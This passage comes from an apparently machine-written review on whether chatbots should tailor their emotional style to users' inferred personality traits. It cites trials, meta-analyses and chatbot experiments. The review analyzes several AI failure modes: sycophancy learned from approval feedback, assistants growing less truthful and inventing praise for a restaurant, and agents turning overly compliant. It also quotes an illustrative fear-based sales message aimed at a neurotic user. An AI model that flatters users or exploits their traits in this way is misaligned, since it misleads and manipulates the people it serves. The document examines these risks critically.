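Errors can also differ between groups of users. Among the Facebook users that Peters and Matz studied, women reported higher neuroticism than men, but the models' scores showed no significant difference. If neuroticism is the right guide to how much comfort people need, a chatbot that relied on those scores would have underestimated how much more comfort women needed than men. The models' errors were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. However, the models were about as accurate at ranking men against other men as at ranking women against other women.

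Peters and colleagues found only a few differences by gender, age, race, education or income in their GPT-4 conversations. They call this preliminary because their sample was small. They had to split age, for example, into just two groups. Ringwald and colleagues couldn't test for such differences in the diaries. The University of Michigan lists age, gender and race among the open questions about Wright and colleagues' work.

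Evidence from outside the United States and Europe is discouraging, though it concerns demographics rather than personality. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. From anonymized logs, a model mistook half of the women for men and didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. It misidentified the nationality of about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as American or British. If a model mistakes a Pakistani grandmother for a young American man, it may also misjudge whether her politeness reflects her personality or local manners.

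## How far the therapy findings apply to chatbots

None of the trials on alcohol problems or depression tested a chatbot's tone, so citing them against trait tailoring is arguing by analogy. Smith and Sechrest warned that researchers can't apply an interaction to new conditions unless they know exactly which feature of the treatment interacted with which feature of the client. The same caution applies to trials that found no interaction.

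### How a chat differs from a course of therapy

The trials compared whole treatments. Project MATCH clients who got cognitive-behavioral instead of motivational therapy had three times as many sessions, different exercises, a different account of the problem and a therapist with a different manner. The other differences could have hidden any benefit of matching the therapist's manner to the client. The therapists in every group were also trained professionals who listened, so the trials probably varied warmth much less than a chatbot could.

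Smith and Sechrest thought that if therapy works mainly through the relationship between client and therapist, the only matching left to study would be pairing people who could form a good relationship. They saw little practical value in this because clinics can rarely turn clients away until a better-suited therapist is available. That obstacle doesn't exist for a chatbot, which can take a different manner with every user.

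The outcomes differ too. The alcohol trials measured drinking over a year or more, when much besides therapy can affect it. A study of clients' perspectives, conducted alongside the British trial, pointed to pressure from other people, events that triggered a decision, and counseling elsewhere as reasons for change. The UKATT Research Team suggested that, seen this way, any match between client and therapy would be an insignificant part of the whole process. How someone feels ten minutes after reading a reply depends much more on the reply, so matching its style to the reader might have a detectable effect even if matching therapy to client had none on drinking a year later. But this argument only allows a designer to promise short-term relief.

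A chatbot can also change its style in the next message. This removes one of Smith and Sechrest's objections to matching, the cost of keeping two treatments available. Because the chatbot can adjust when a user reacts badly, it has less need to guess the user's traits, and a wrong guess is less serious.

Finally, companies can run far larger experiments. Project MATCH took years to enroll 1,726 people, while a company with millions of users could randomly assign styles to 100,000 of them. Experiments of that size could detect small interactions that the therapy trials were too small to rule out. The company could also stop the model from compensating for a poor match, which therapists may have done.

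### What carries over

People have the same personality whether they are using a chatbot or seeing a therapist. Project MATCH's prediction about anger concerned how people react to being told what to do, and a chatbot can tell people what to do as easily as a therapist can. The British trial's failure to replicate the anger result therefore also counts against the chatbot version of the idea.

Two chatbot styles also have more in common than two therapies do. The reassuring and challenging replies to the user with the failed presentation make the same point about weak evidence and take about as long to read. A trait can affect which reply works better only through the parts that differ. Twelve-step and motivational therapy differed in many more ways, over weeks of treatment, yet produced at most modest reversals. A narrow difference in tone could still interact with personality more strongly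 than the broad differences between therapies do, since the effects of a therapy's many parts might cancel out. That possibility is worth testing, but it isn't grounds for expecting a positive result.

A chatbot's guess about a trait is also less accurate than a clinic's questionnaire. Project MATCH assessed each client for about eight hours, while GPT-4's guesses after ordinary helpful conversations correlated with questionnaire scores at only 0.12. Even if matching style to a trait helped as much as it did for anger, a chatbot's users would get only part of the benefit.

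A company might try to avoid this problem by tailoring only for people with extreme traits. The UKATT Research Team checked for matching effects at the extremes of its measures and found no sign of them. A chatbot would also have trouble identifying these people, since most of those it rated in the most neurotic fifth wouldn't belong there.

### The parallel with learning styles

Teachers have long heard a similar claim, that students learn better when teaching matches their learning style. On this view, a "visual learner" should get diagrams and a "verbal learner" should get text. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, set out what an experiment would have to do to support it:

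1. Divide students into groups by learning style.
2. Randomly assign the students in each group to different teaching methods.
3. Give everyone the same test.
4. Find that the method that works best for one group is not the method that works best for another.

The last requirement is a crossover interaction, the same reversal that trait tailoring needs.

Pashler and colleagues found thousands of articles on learning styles but only one study that arguably passed the test, and it had serious flaws. Several well-designed studies found no benefit from matching instruction to learning style. In one, Massa and Mayer gave students a computer lesson on electronics with help screens that used either extra text or diagrams. They sorted students into verbal and visual learners using nearly 20 measures, and students did no better with the help that matched their type.

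The review found some encouraging evidence about personality. In a few studies, mostly of mathematics teaching, students did better with less guidance if they believed their results depended on their own actions, and with more guidance if they attributed their results to outside causes. Pashler and colleagues call the evidence modest, and several of the results were only marginally significant. The finding is similar to Beutler's claim about reactance, which also concerns how much direction a person should get. The review found firmer support for adapting lessons to what students already know, which a teacher can find out by asking.

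In *Is it really a neuromyth?*, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024) combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants. Students did better with matched than with unmatched teaching by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). This kind of average can be positive even when everyone should get the same teaching, so on its own it doesn't show that teaching should be matched.

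In one of the studies, matched teaching raised auditory learners' scores on a delayed test by 2.58 standard deviations but lowered visual learners' scores by 1.47. The auditory method was therefore better for both groups, yet the average advantage of matching across the two is (2.58 − 1.47)/2, or about 0.56. A school that used these results to match students to methods would lower its visual learners' scores.

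Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger therefore also counted crossovers, where matching helped at least two kinds of learner. They found crossovers on only 11 of 42 outcome measures (26%), mostly in studies that didn't meet quality standards. They counted any advantage, however small. If matching did nothing and two teaching methods were equally good, each of two groups would have an even chance of appearing to benefit from matching. Both would then appear to benefit about a quarter of the time by chance, which is close to the 26% they found.

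In 85% of the studies, researchers left out participants whose scores didn't place them clearly in one style. A chatbot can't leave out users with middling personalities, who are the majority. In one experiment, researchers falsely told students that they were visual or verbal learners. The students did better with materials that matched the false label, while matching their real scores made no difference. A chatbot that told users it had adapted to their personality might get better results whether or not its guess was right.

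Hattie and O'Leary's later review of 17 meta-analyses found an effect of just 0.04 for matching teaching to students' learning styles, according to the abstract in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). University of Twente's *Why is it time to move beyond Learning Styles?* reports that the meta-analyses covered more than 100,000 students. Hattie and O'Leary also found an average correlation of 0.24 between learning styles and achievement in studies that didn't test matching, but these studies often confused learning styles with study strategies.

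Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found a positive average effect but advise against widespread matching. They point out that some improvements teachers can make for everyone have larger effects. For example, when a lesson includes pictures, having students listen to the words instead of reading them has an effect size of 0.70. Chatbot designers face a similar choice between improving the default style and sorting users into types.

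### What a trait guess could add

The calculation below illustrates how much trait tailoring could achieve if an interaction did exist. Its numbers are not estimates from chatbot data.

Let D be how much more a person benefits from style A than from style B, in standard deviations of the outcome. Across users, D is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chatbot's guess is also normally distributed, and its correlation with D is ρ. If μ is zero or more, a company that knows nothing about individual users should give everyone style A, so a guess helps only when it correctly moves someone to B.

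The chatbot uses its guess to predict each user's D. The predictions vary less than the real values do, with a standard deviation of s = ρσ. The chatbot gives style B to the users whose predicted D is below zero. Each of them gains, on average, the amount by which the prediction falls below zero, and nobody else's treatment changes. Averaged over all users, the gain is

s·φ(μ/s) − μ·Φ(−μ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below a point.

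Suppose σ is 0.3, which *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* treats as a moderate amount of variation in how individuals respond to a treatment (0.1 is small and 0.6 is large). Suppose also that a trait correlates with D at 0.3 and that the model's guess correlates with the trait at 0.4, about the same correlation a trained model achieved when inferring neuroticism from interviews. If the guess is related to D only through the trait, ρ is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and s is 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036.

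If neither style is better on average (μ = 0), the gain from tailoring is 0.036 × 0.399, or about 0.014 standard deviations. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about a seventh of a point. If style A is better by 0.1 standard deviations on average, the chatbot will predict that only about 0.3% of users do better with B, and the gain almost disappears.

More favorable assumptions raise the gain:

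| Assumptions | Gain if μ = 0 | Gain if μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.014 | 0.00003 |
| Benefits vary twice as much (σ = 0.6) | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| The model reads the trait perfectly | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| σ = 0.6, trait correlates with D at 0.6, guess correlates with trait at 0.7 | 0.101 | 0.058 |
| σ = 0.3, but the model knows each user's D exactly | 0.120 | 0.076 |

When μ is 0, the gain is proportional to σ and to each of the two correlations. Better personality inference alone can't make trait tailoring worthwhile if traits only weakly predict which style a person needs. Even perfect inference of the trait would give a gain of only 0.036.

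A σ of 0.3 may be too high for two tones of voice. Terhorst, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects in Internet- and Mobile-Based Interventions for Depression*, analyzed 102 trials of digital programs with 19,758 participants. Final depression scores varied no more among people who used the programs than in control groups, so there was no overall sign that the programs helped some people much more than others. The variation did increase with the severity of depression, which suggests that matching may help severely depressed users more. But these trials compared programs with control conditions, such as a waiting list, so they can't show how much D would vary between two styles.

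A model might raise ρ by combining many facts about a person instead of relying on one trait. *Personalization of Treatment for Patients with Childhood-Abuse-Related Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* did this for 149 patients. Those who happened to get the treatment the model favored improved by 23 points on a symptom scale, compared with 19 for the others (d = 0.55). This difference is suspiciously large, because if neither treatment was better on average, D would have to vary by about 0.7 standard deviations to produce it, even if the model predicted D perfectly. The researchers also tested the model on one patient at a time, as in the analyses of anxiety therapy whose advantage disappeared under a stricter test.

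The formula also assumes that D follows a normal distribution. If instead a small group of users reacted very badly to the usual style and a trait identified them well, tailoring could help them a lot. That would be a good reason to make an exception for this group, which needs less information than a five-trait profile of every user.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction in the first row of the table, a company would need about 24,000 users. A large chatbot company could easily run an experiment of that size, though a clinic could not. Even if the result were statistically significant, acting on it would produce a gain of at most 0.014 standard deviations. That tiny benefit would add up across millions of users, and each tailored reply costs almost nothing to produce, but the errors and the privacy risks of keeping profiles would add up too.

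### Trying both styles on the same person

A chatbot could test directly which style suits a user instead of inferring it from a personality trait. It would choose at random between reassuring and challenging replies on similar occasions, record how the user did after each, and gradually favor whichever worked better.

Therapists call this kind of study a single-case experiment. *Leveraging Single-Case Experimental Designs to Promote Personalized Psychological Treatment* describes how an outpatient clinic can use such experiments to personalize therapy. It warns that researchers may be wrong if they infer changes within one person from differences between people. For example, anxious people might do better with reassurance on average, while a particular anxious person does better when challenged.

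The formula can show how quickly a chatbot might learn. If σ stays at 0.3 and μ at 0, and a user's outcomes vary between occasions by one standard deviation for reasons unrelated to style, then after n tries of each style, the difference between the two averages correlates with the user's true D at σ/√(σ² + 2/n).

| What the chatbot uses | Correlation with D | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The trait guess | 0.12 | 0.014 |
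| One try of each style | 0.21 | 0.025 |
| Ten tries of each style | 0.56 | 0.067 |

Under these assumptions, trying each style once is more informative than the trait guess, even though a single try is a very noisy test. If outcomes varied twice as much, trying each style once would be slightly less informative than the guess, but trying each twice would be more informative.

These figures apply only if the same style keeps suiting the same person. If someone's needs change from one occasion to the next, a chatbot learns little by averaging across occasions. A user might take years to have twenty similar bad evenings, and would get the worse style on half of them. The method also works only for outcomes that follow soon after a reply. If someone feels more confident at work six months later, the chatbot can't tell which of its replies helped.

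Researchers have ways to reduce the trial and error. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026) uses bandit methods, which try several options, here styles such as concise and uplifting, and shift toward those that earn better feedback. After an initial period of exploration, the system groups users who seem to respond alike and pools their feedback, so each user benefits from what others have tried. The groups are based on reactions to replies, so designers need no theory linking personality to style. However, the researchers tested the method on reward scores they had constructed for two groups of users. Such a test can show how quickly the system finds the highest-scoring style, but not whether that style helps anyone.

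Supporters of the third view could still object to the record this creates. A note that a user "does better when challenged" is a lasting inference about something the user never stated, even though it isn't a personality trait.

### When the signal is approval

A chatbot that learns from experience needs a measure of success, and the easiest one to collect is whether the user liked the reply. Suppose the user with the failed presentation gives every reassuring reply a thumbs-up, even though challenging replies would be more likely to get them to ask a colleague what people really thought. The chatbot will learn to reassure, and further feedback will only reinforce this mistake. This is one way personalization can lead to sycophancy.

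Research on learning styles shows that people don't necessarily benefit from getting what they prefer. Pashler and colleagues accept that people have real and fairly stable preferences about how to study, but argue that these preferences aren't evidence of which teaching works. In Massa and Mayer's research, questionnaires about students' preferences predicted whether they chose verbal or pictorial help. A system that learned from those choices would have seemed to personalize successfully, even though matched help didn't improve test scores.

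Something similar can happen when people talk to machines. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ruijten, in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved people's perceptions of the system but didn't make it more persuasive. A dominant style was more persuasive, but people liked it less.

In the illustration, suppose a chatbot knew exactly which style each user preferred, and the two styles were equally popular and equally helpful on average. If the correlation between how much more users liked one style and how much more they benefited from it were 0.2, giving each user the style they preferred would improve outcomes by 0.024 standard deviations over using one style for everyone. Knowing exactly which style helped each user more would improve them by 0.12. If the correlation were −0.2, following users' preferences would make outcomes 0.024 standard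 deviations worse than using one style for everyone, even though users' ratings would rise.

A company could use a better measure, such as asking a week later whether the user had talked to the colleague and how it went. But far fewer people would answer than would tap a thumbs-up, and those who did might be the ones for whom it had gone well.

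## Experiments with chatbots matched to users' personalities

Several research teams have tested personality matching by giving people chatbots with personalities similar to or different from their own, so their results don't depend on an analogy with therapy. However, most of the experiments measured how much people liked the chatbot, not whether it helped them.

### Chatbots that mirror their users

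In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026), Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues ran three experiments and recruited 100 people for each. Participants chatted by text with two versions of an OpenAI model, knowing both were AI. The researchers instructed the model to write like a person chatting with a friend. Participants then rated each version on six statements, including "I felt that they understood me" and "I would chat with them again". The affiliation score was the average of the six ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2.

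The last experiment is the most direct test. The researchers preregistered their hypothesis and planned analysis. Participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire, then one version of the chatbot imitated their profile and another imitated its exact opposite. For example, someone who scored 2 for openness and −1 for agreeableness, on scales from −2 to 2, met one chatbot with those scores and another with −2 and 1. On average, people felt closer to the matching version by 0.57 standard deviations, and 64% gave it the higher score.

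The other 36% felt at least as close to the chatbot with the opposite personality. If a company matched its chatbot's personality to each user's, more than a third of users might like the result no better than its opposite.

Participants may also have preferred the mirror, on average, mostly because it was pleasant rather than because it resembled them. The mirrors wrote more positive messages than the opposites, by a full standard deviation, and fewer negative ones. An agreeable person's mirror is kind and their opposite is disagreeable, and most people would probably prefer the kind one whatever their own personality. Agreeable and extraverted participants preferred the mirror most strongly, and their mirrors were probably the most pleasant company. The researchers could have separated the effect of similarity from that of pleasantness by also giving each participant somebody else's mirror.

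Participants with more pronounced personalities more strongly preferred the chatbot that mirrored them. Those with middling scores, which most people have, talked to two fairly similar chatbots and had less reason to prefer either.

The two earlier experiments each varied a single characteristic. In one, 89 people chatted with an anxious version of a chatbot, which used words like "worry" and "nervous", and with a calm version. People with more symptoms of anxiety felt closer to the anxious version than other people did (a correlation of 0.30). But participants as a whole much preferred the calm version (an average score of 0.61, compared with −0.20). The correlation would also be positive if anxious people preferred the calm version too but disliked the anxious one less than others did, in which case everyone should get the calm version.

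In the other experiment, 97 people used an extraverted and an introverted version of a chatbot. The more extraverted people were, the closer they felt to the extraverted version (0.28). Introverts felt no closer to the introverted version than extraverts did.

All three experiments measured participants' personalities with questionnaires. A chatbot that had to infer personality from ordinary conversations would match its users much less accurately. The researchers also told participants that the aim was to see whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. That is a reasonable way to study friendship, but none of the participants had come to the chatbot with a problem.

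### Similar or opposite

Mirroring is based on the theory that people get along best with a partner who resembles them. The rival theory is that they prefer one who makes up for what they lack. Earlier experiments support both theories, according to *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026).

A much larger experiment found evidence against matching a chatbot's personality to the user's. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the model to behave like an extravert or an introvert and to argue for or against the proposal. Participants reported their own extraversion and opinions beforehand and rated the model from 1 to 5 afterward.

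Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted version about equally, but introverts rated the introverted version lower than extraverts did on competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction. The two versions had almost the same average trust ratings, 3.42 and 3.37, which implies that extraverts trusted the introverted version slightly more than the extraverted one. This small difference would favor giving people a chatbot with the opposite personality. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner.

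This is the reverse of what Castiello and colleagues found for the same trait, so the two studies support opposite chatbot designs. The larger study deserves more weight, though the chatbot personality that works best may differ between a short debate about taxes and a friendly chat. The two teams may also have meant different things by an extraverted chatbot. When Dregger and colleagues analyzed people's ratings of chatbots in three experiments with 395 participants, extraversion didn't emerge as a separate dimension. A standard human personality questionnaire also gave unreliable results when people used it to describe a chatbot.

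When Eder and colleagues analyzed matches in opinion and extraversion together, sharing a participant's opinion clearly raised ratings of competence, trust and satisfaction, while sharing their level of extraversion, if anything, lowered them slightly. If a personalized chatbot gets better ratings than an ordinary one, the reason may be that it agrees with its users more, which is a form of sycophancy.

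*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* reports that users' traits affected which style they preferred. For instance, more extraverted users favored less friendly language. But the 162 choices analyzed came from only ten people, which is too few to show how preferences vary with personality.

### A moderate personality or a similar one

The effect of similarity between user and chatbot is easy to confuse with the effect of a style that suits nearly everyone. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) asked 150 American adults to plan a one-day trip to New York with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Fifty people used a version that was low in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability, fifty used one that was moderate in all five traits, and fifty used one that was high in all five.

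The moderate version scored higher than the low version on all six ratings, including trust, enjoyment and likeability, and higher than the high version on perceived intelligence and likeability. This comparison needed no information about the participants.

Rahman and Desai also calculated how similar each participant was to their chatbot. They took the difference between the two on each of five traits, scored from 1 to 5, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. They divided this distance by the largest possible one, √80, and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. Greater similarity was associated with higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30.

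But similarity depended heavily on which chatbot people got. The sample's average scores were 4.08 for openness, 3.73 for conscientiousness, 2.63 for extraversion, 4.02 for agreeableness and 3.48 for emotional stability.

| Chatbot | Its score on every trait | Similarity to the average participant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.34 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.80 |
| High | 5 | 0.62 |

The moderate version was the most similar to the average participant and also the most popular, while the low version was the least similar and the least popular. This pattern alone would produce a correlation between similarity and ratings, even if no participant cared whether a chatbot resembled them.

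A fairer test compares people who used the same version. When Rahman and Desai controlled for the version, similarity explained at most another 2.5% of the variation in ratings. The result for trust was borderline, and the others weren't statistically significant. They rightly point out that 150 people may be too few to detect a small effect. They also recommend that designers aim for matching, but their data support choosing a good default much more strongly.

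### One message or many

A matched style might have an effect only after many messages, as people come to feel that the chatbot knows them. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, tried to separate the effect of a single message from that of repeated exposure. Ninety people described five moments from the past week in detail, including their mood and what they were doing. For each moment, eight versions of a GPT-4o system decided whether to send a message encouraging physical activity and, if so, wrote one. Four of the versions had the person's Big Five scores.

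Participants rated 2,345 messages, or about 26 each. When the researchers compared messages sent to the same person, those written using personality scores did no better than the others on any of 17 ratings, including how personal, appropriate or engaging they seemed.

People who saw a higher share of messages written using their personality scores gave better ratings on 14 of the 17 measures. On the positive measures, such as appropriateness, ratings differed by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale between people with the lowest and highest shares. Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport may build through exposure.

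This is hard to reconcile with the finding that individual messages had no effect. The share ranged only from 40% to 57%, or from about 10 to 15 messages for someone who saw 26. Those five extra messages were rated no better than the rest, so they would have had to improve people's opinion of all the messages they saw.

Another explanation is that people with a higher share differed in some other way. The researchers didn't assign the shares at random, because each version of the system controlled when it sent a message. They found only weak links between the share and the characteristics they measured, but they couldn't rule out links with characteristics they hadn't measured. Participants also rated hypothetical messages in a single session, so the study can't show what happens over weeks of real use. Hofer and colleagues call for longer trials that randomize the messages.

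### Matching and the quality of work

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) measured the work people produced with AI agents rather than their opinions of the agents. The experiment randomly paired 1,258 Americans with agents and gave them 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank. Each agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images. A line in its instructions made it high or low on each Big Five trait. The teams produced 7,266 ads, and a separate group of 1,168 people rated them.

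Some combinations of human and AI personality affected the quality of the ads. Quality fell by 0.39 standard deviations when extraverts worked with conscientious agents, by 0.29 when conscientious people worked with agreeable agents, and by 0.26 when neurotic people worked with conscientious agents. Ju and Aral corrected for the number of combinations they tested, so chance is unlikely to explain all of these results.

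Neither theory of matching explains the pattern. Extraverts wrote better text with extraverted agents, and conscientious people with conscientious ones, which supports matching by similarity. But conscientious people also did better with open agents, and open people with conscientious ones. Based on the chat logs, Ju and Aral suggest that the AI may have become too compliant in the three worst combinations. In those combinations, it challenged its partner slightly less and followed directions slightly more than an agent low in the same trait did.

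This is the best evidence that the right AI personality can depend on the user's own. However, the researchers didn't assign new people to the combinations that had worked best, so nobody knows how much a company would gain by using them. Conscientious agents also produced worse text on average, so a better default for everyone may be part of the solution for extraverts. The results come from partners writing ads together and may not apply to helping someone who is upset.

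### Knowing the trait or following the conversation

None of these experiments compared matching with responsiveness. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* did, but with simulated users. In 9,000 conversations, a language model with an assigned personality asked a second model, the assistant, for help finding a hotel or restaurant. The assistant was told either nothing about personality, to adapt to whatever personality it noticed, or the user's true trait. Two other models compared pairs of conversations and chose the one that would have satisfied the user more.

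The table shows how often each version won, with ties left out:

| Comparison | All users | Neurotic users | Disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to adapt vs. no information | 60% to 35% | 68% to 31% | 55% to 44% |
| True trait vs. no information | 57% to 39% | 64% to 35% | 32% to 68% |
| Instruction to adapt vs. true trait | 52% to 43% | 59% to 40% | 77% to 23% |

Instructing the assistant models to adapt to the conversation worked slightly better than giving them a label for the user's trait, even though the label was always right, which no real system could achieve. The label did the most harm with disagreeable users, because it made two of the three models' own replies hostile. It helped more than the instruction to adapt for four of the ten kinds of user, including extraverted and open ones.

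Both forms of adaptation made the assistants less truthful. On a five-point scale, truthfulness averaged 4.71 when assistants had no information about personality, 4.61 when they were instructed to adapt, and 4.54 when they were told the user's true trait. Assistants told the true trait beat those with no information most often with open users (82% to 17%) and extraverted users (73% to 26%). Truthfulness also fell the most with these users, by about 0.6 points for each group. An assistant that matches a user's enthusiasm for a restaurant may invent good things to say about it.

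Simulated users may make responsiveness look better than it is. The researchers told them to show their trait in every conversation, whereas a real person may just type "table for two, Friday", which reveals nothing about their personality. When people judged 175 of the pairs, they agreed with the AI judges in 59% of cases and with each other in only 47%. Like the AI judges, these people were onlookers, so the study can't show which assistant a real user would have preferred, let alone which would have helped.

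### Liking and lasting benefit

Most matching experiments ask people to rate how a conversation felt, and the feeling may not last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user with AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI put people in a better mood in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage shrank with repeated use. After a month, there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to make a benefit larger than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. The study didn't match the AI to anyone's personality, but it shows that a style can improve how people feel in the moment without giving them a lasting benefit.

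Users also can't compare the help they got with what another style would have given them. Ju and Aral asked participants how well they had worked with the AI, and no personality combination reliably affected their answers, even though some combinations affected the ads. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed this effect. In the trip-planning study, 41 of the 50 people with the moderate chatbot, the version people liked best, finished all seven steps in time, compared with 44 for the low version and 45 for the high one. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest that the most popular version was the most useful.

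Self-reports can even contradict actual effects. In a study by Eder and colleagues, participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more persuasive but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed.

Replies that people find comforting may also be bad for them. In the experiment on anxiety by Castiello and colleagues, participants wrote more negative messages to the anxious chatbot than to the calm one, and the difference was larger for more anxious participants. Suppose the user with the failed presentation is anxious, and a chatbot mirrors this by replying, "I'd be mortified too. I never stop worrying about what people at work think of me." The user might feel understood and spend the evening going over everything that went wrong. The experiment was too short to show whether such conversations do harm, and high affiliation scores don't rule it out.

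Whether users like a chatbot matters because it can't help people who stop using it. But continued use doesn't ensure that the chatbot helps them, and an emotional style could keep people using it by encouraging dependence.

### The missing long-term trial

No published trial appears to have tested whether matching a chatbot's emotional style to users' traits changes their wellbeing, distress or behavior over weeks. The closest evidence comes from chatbot trials that didn't vary this match.

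*Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, a meta-analysis of randomized trials, found that chatbots reduced general distress by about 0.33 standard deviations across 12 comparisons. The effect was larger in studies whose chatbots offered personalization. But this compares different trials, whose chatbots may have differed in many other ways. Personalization can also mean adjusting goals or exercises without considering personality.

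Long trials are feasible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, and measured outcomes including emotional dependence on the chatbot. A similar trial could vary how well the chatbot's style matched the user's personality.

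### What a decisive trial needs

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to at least three groups, with one getting a style matched to their traits, one a mismatched style, and one a good default that responded to what people said without using a profile. Dregger and colleagues criticize earlier experiments on chatbot personality for having no control group, which made the effect of each personality unclear. The mirror experiment has the same weakness, because a well-designed ordinary chatbot might have beaten both the mirror and the opposite. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did include a default in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a pilot trial with 185 adults that compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only completed assessments.

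Invented results on a ten-point scale of wellbeing show why all three groups are necessary:

| Matched | Mismatched | Good default | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 7 | The match matters, but tailoring adds nothing to a good default |
| 7 | 7 | 6.5 | Extra instructions about style help, whether or not they fit the user |
| 7 | 6 | 6.5 | Tailoring helps |

Without the default group, the first result would look like a success for tailoring. Without the mismatched group, so would the second.

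The matched and mismatched groups should also contain the same mix of styles. Suppose half the users are anxious and in theory need reassurance, while the calm half need challenge. In the mismatched group, anxious users would get challenge and calm users would get reassurance. Both groups would then be half reassurance and half challenge, so a difference between them couldn't arise just because one style is more pleasant. The mirror experiment lacked this balance, since the mirrors were more positive than the opposites.

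The chatbot should infer the traits from ordinary conversations, as a real product would. Participants could also fill in a personality questionnaire, which the chatbot wouldn't see. If matching failed, a fourth group, with styles matched to the questionnaire scores, would show whether the theory or the inferences were wrong. If that group benefited and the group with inferred traits didn't, the problem would be that the inferences were inaccurate.

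Researchers should measure the main outcomes weeks after the conversations. For the user with the failed presentation, these might include distress a month later, whether the user had asked a colleague for feedback, and how much the user had come to rely on the chatbot. Researchers should also collect ratings at the time of the conversations, to see whether the replies people liked were the ones that helped. They would need to follow up with people who stopped using the chatbot, because otherwise a style could look very successful just because everyone it annoyed had left.

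Such a trial would have to be large. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial in which a whole wellbeing app raised positive feelings by 0.33 standard deviations compared with a control group. A change of tone would probably do much less. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. That is about 144 people per group for a difference of 0.33, but about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1, or 4,700 in a three-group trial. If researchers also measured distress at the start, and the starting and final scores correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the starting scores would roughly halve these numbers. The three-group trial would then need about 2,400 people, less than three times as many as the four-week trial.

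## Whether trait knowledge makes manipulation easier

Critics of trait tailoring argue that matching a chatbot's style to a user's personality does little good, yet they also fear that a company or a swindler who knew the user's personality could do serious harm. These claims seem hard to reconcile, because if a trait barely predicts which reply will comfort someone, it isn't obvious why it should predict which reply could be used to exploit them.

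Manipulation influences a person by bypassing their judgment or exploiting weaknesses in it. Suppose the user with the failed presentation is talking to a chatbot whose maker also sells a public-speaking course. Describing the course and its price is ordinary persuasion. But if the chatbot has rated the user as highly neurotic, it could write, "People remember a collapse like that for years. Tonight is your last chance to enroll." That message would work by frightening a user who is easily frightened.

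Critics worry about three kinds of harm. Knowing someone's traits might make messages to them more persuasive, whether or not the messages are honest. It might also reveal how they are easiest to pressure, for instance through guilt or loneliness. And users might stop questioning a chatbot whose tone always pleases them, and come to depend on it.

### Messages matched to personality

The best evidence for the worry about persuasion comes from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality traits, political ideology or moral values, on subjects such as consumer products and climate action. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, the personalized messages were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones. ChatGPT needed only one short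 instruction that named or described the characteristic to target, so anyone with a list of people's traits could do the same.

Much of this influence was on how persuasive the messages seemed. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports that people in these studies rated messages matched to their personality as more persuasive, especially for extraversion and openness, and in some cases were willing to pay more for a product. But people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on AI that adapts to users' bodily signals, treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

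Studies that used demographic information have had mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* cites one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponents, and other large studies in which such targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the reader's own demographic group raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both, so guessing a reader's group incorrectly can make an appeal less effective.

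*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the studies it reviewed gave everyone the same kind of message instead of personalizing it.

### Larger experiments on political persuasion

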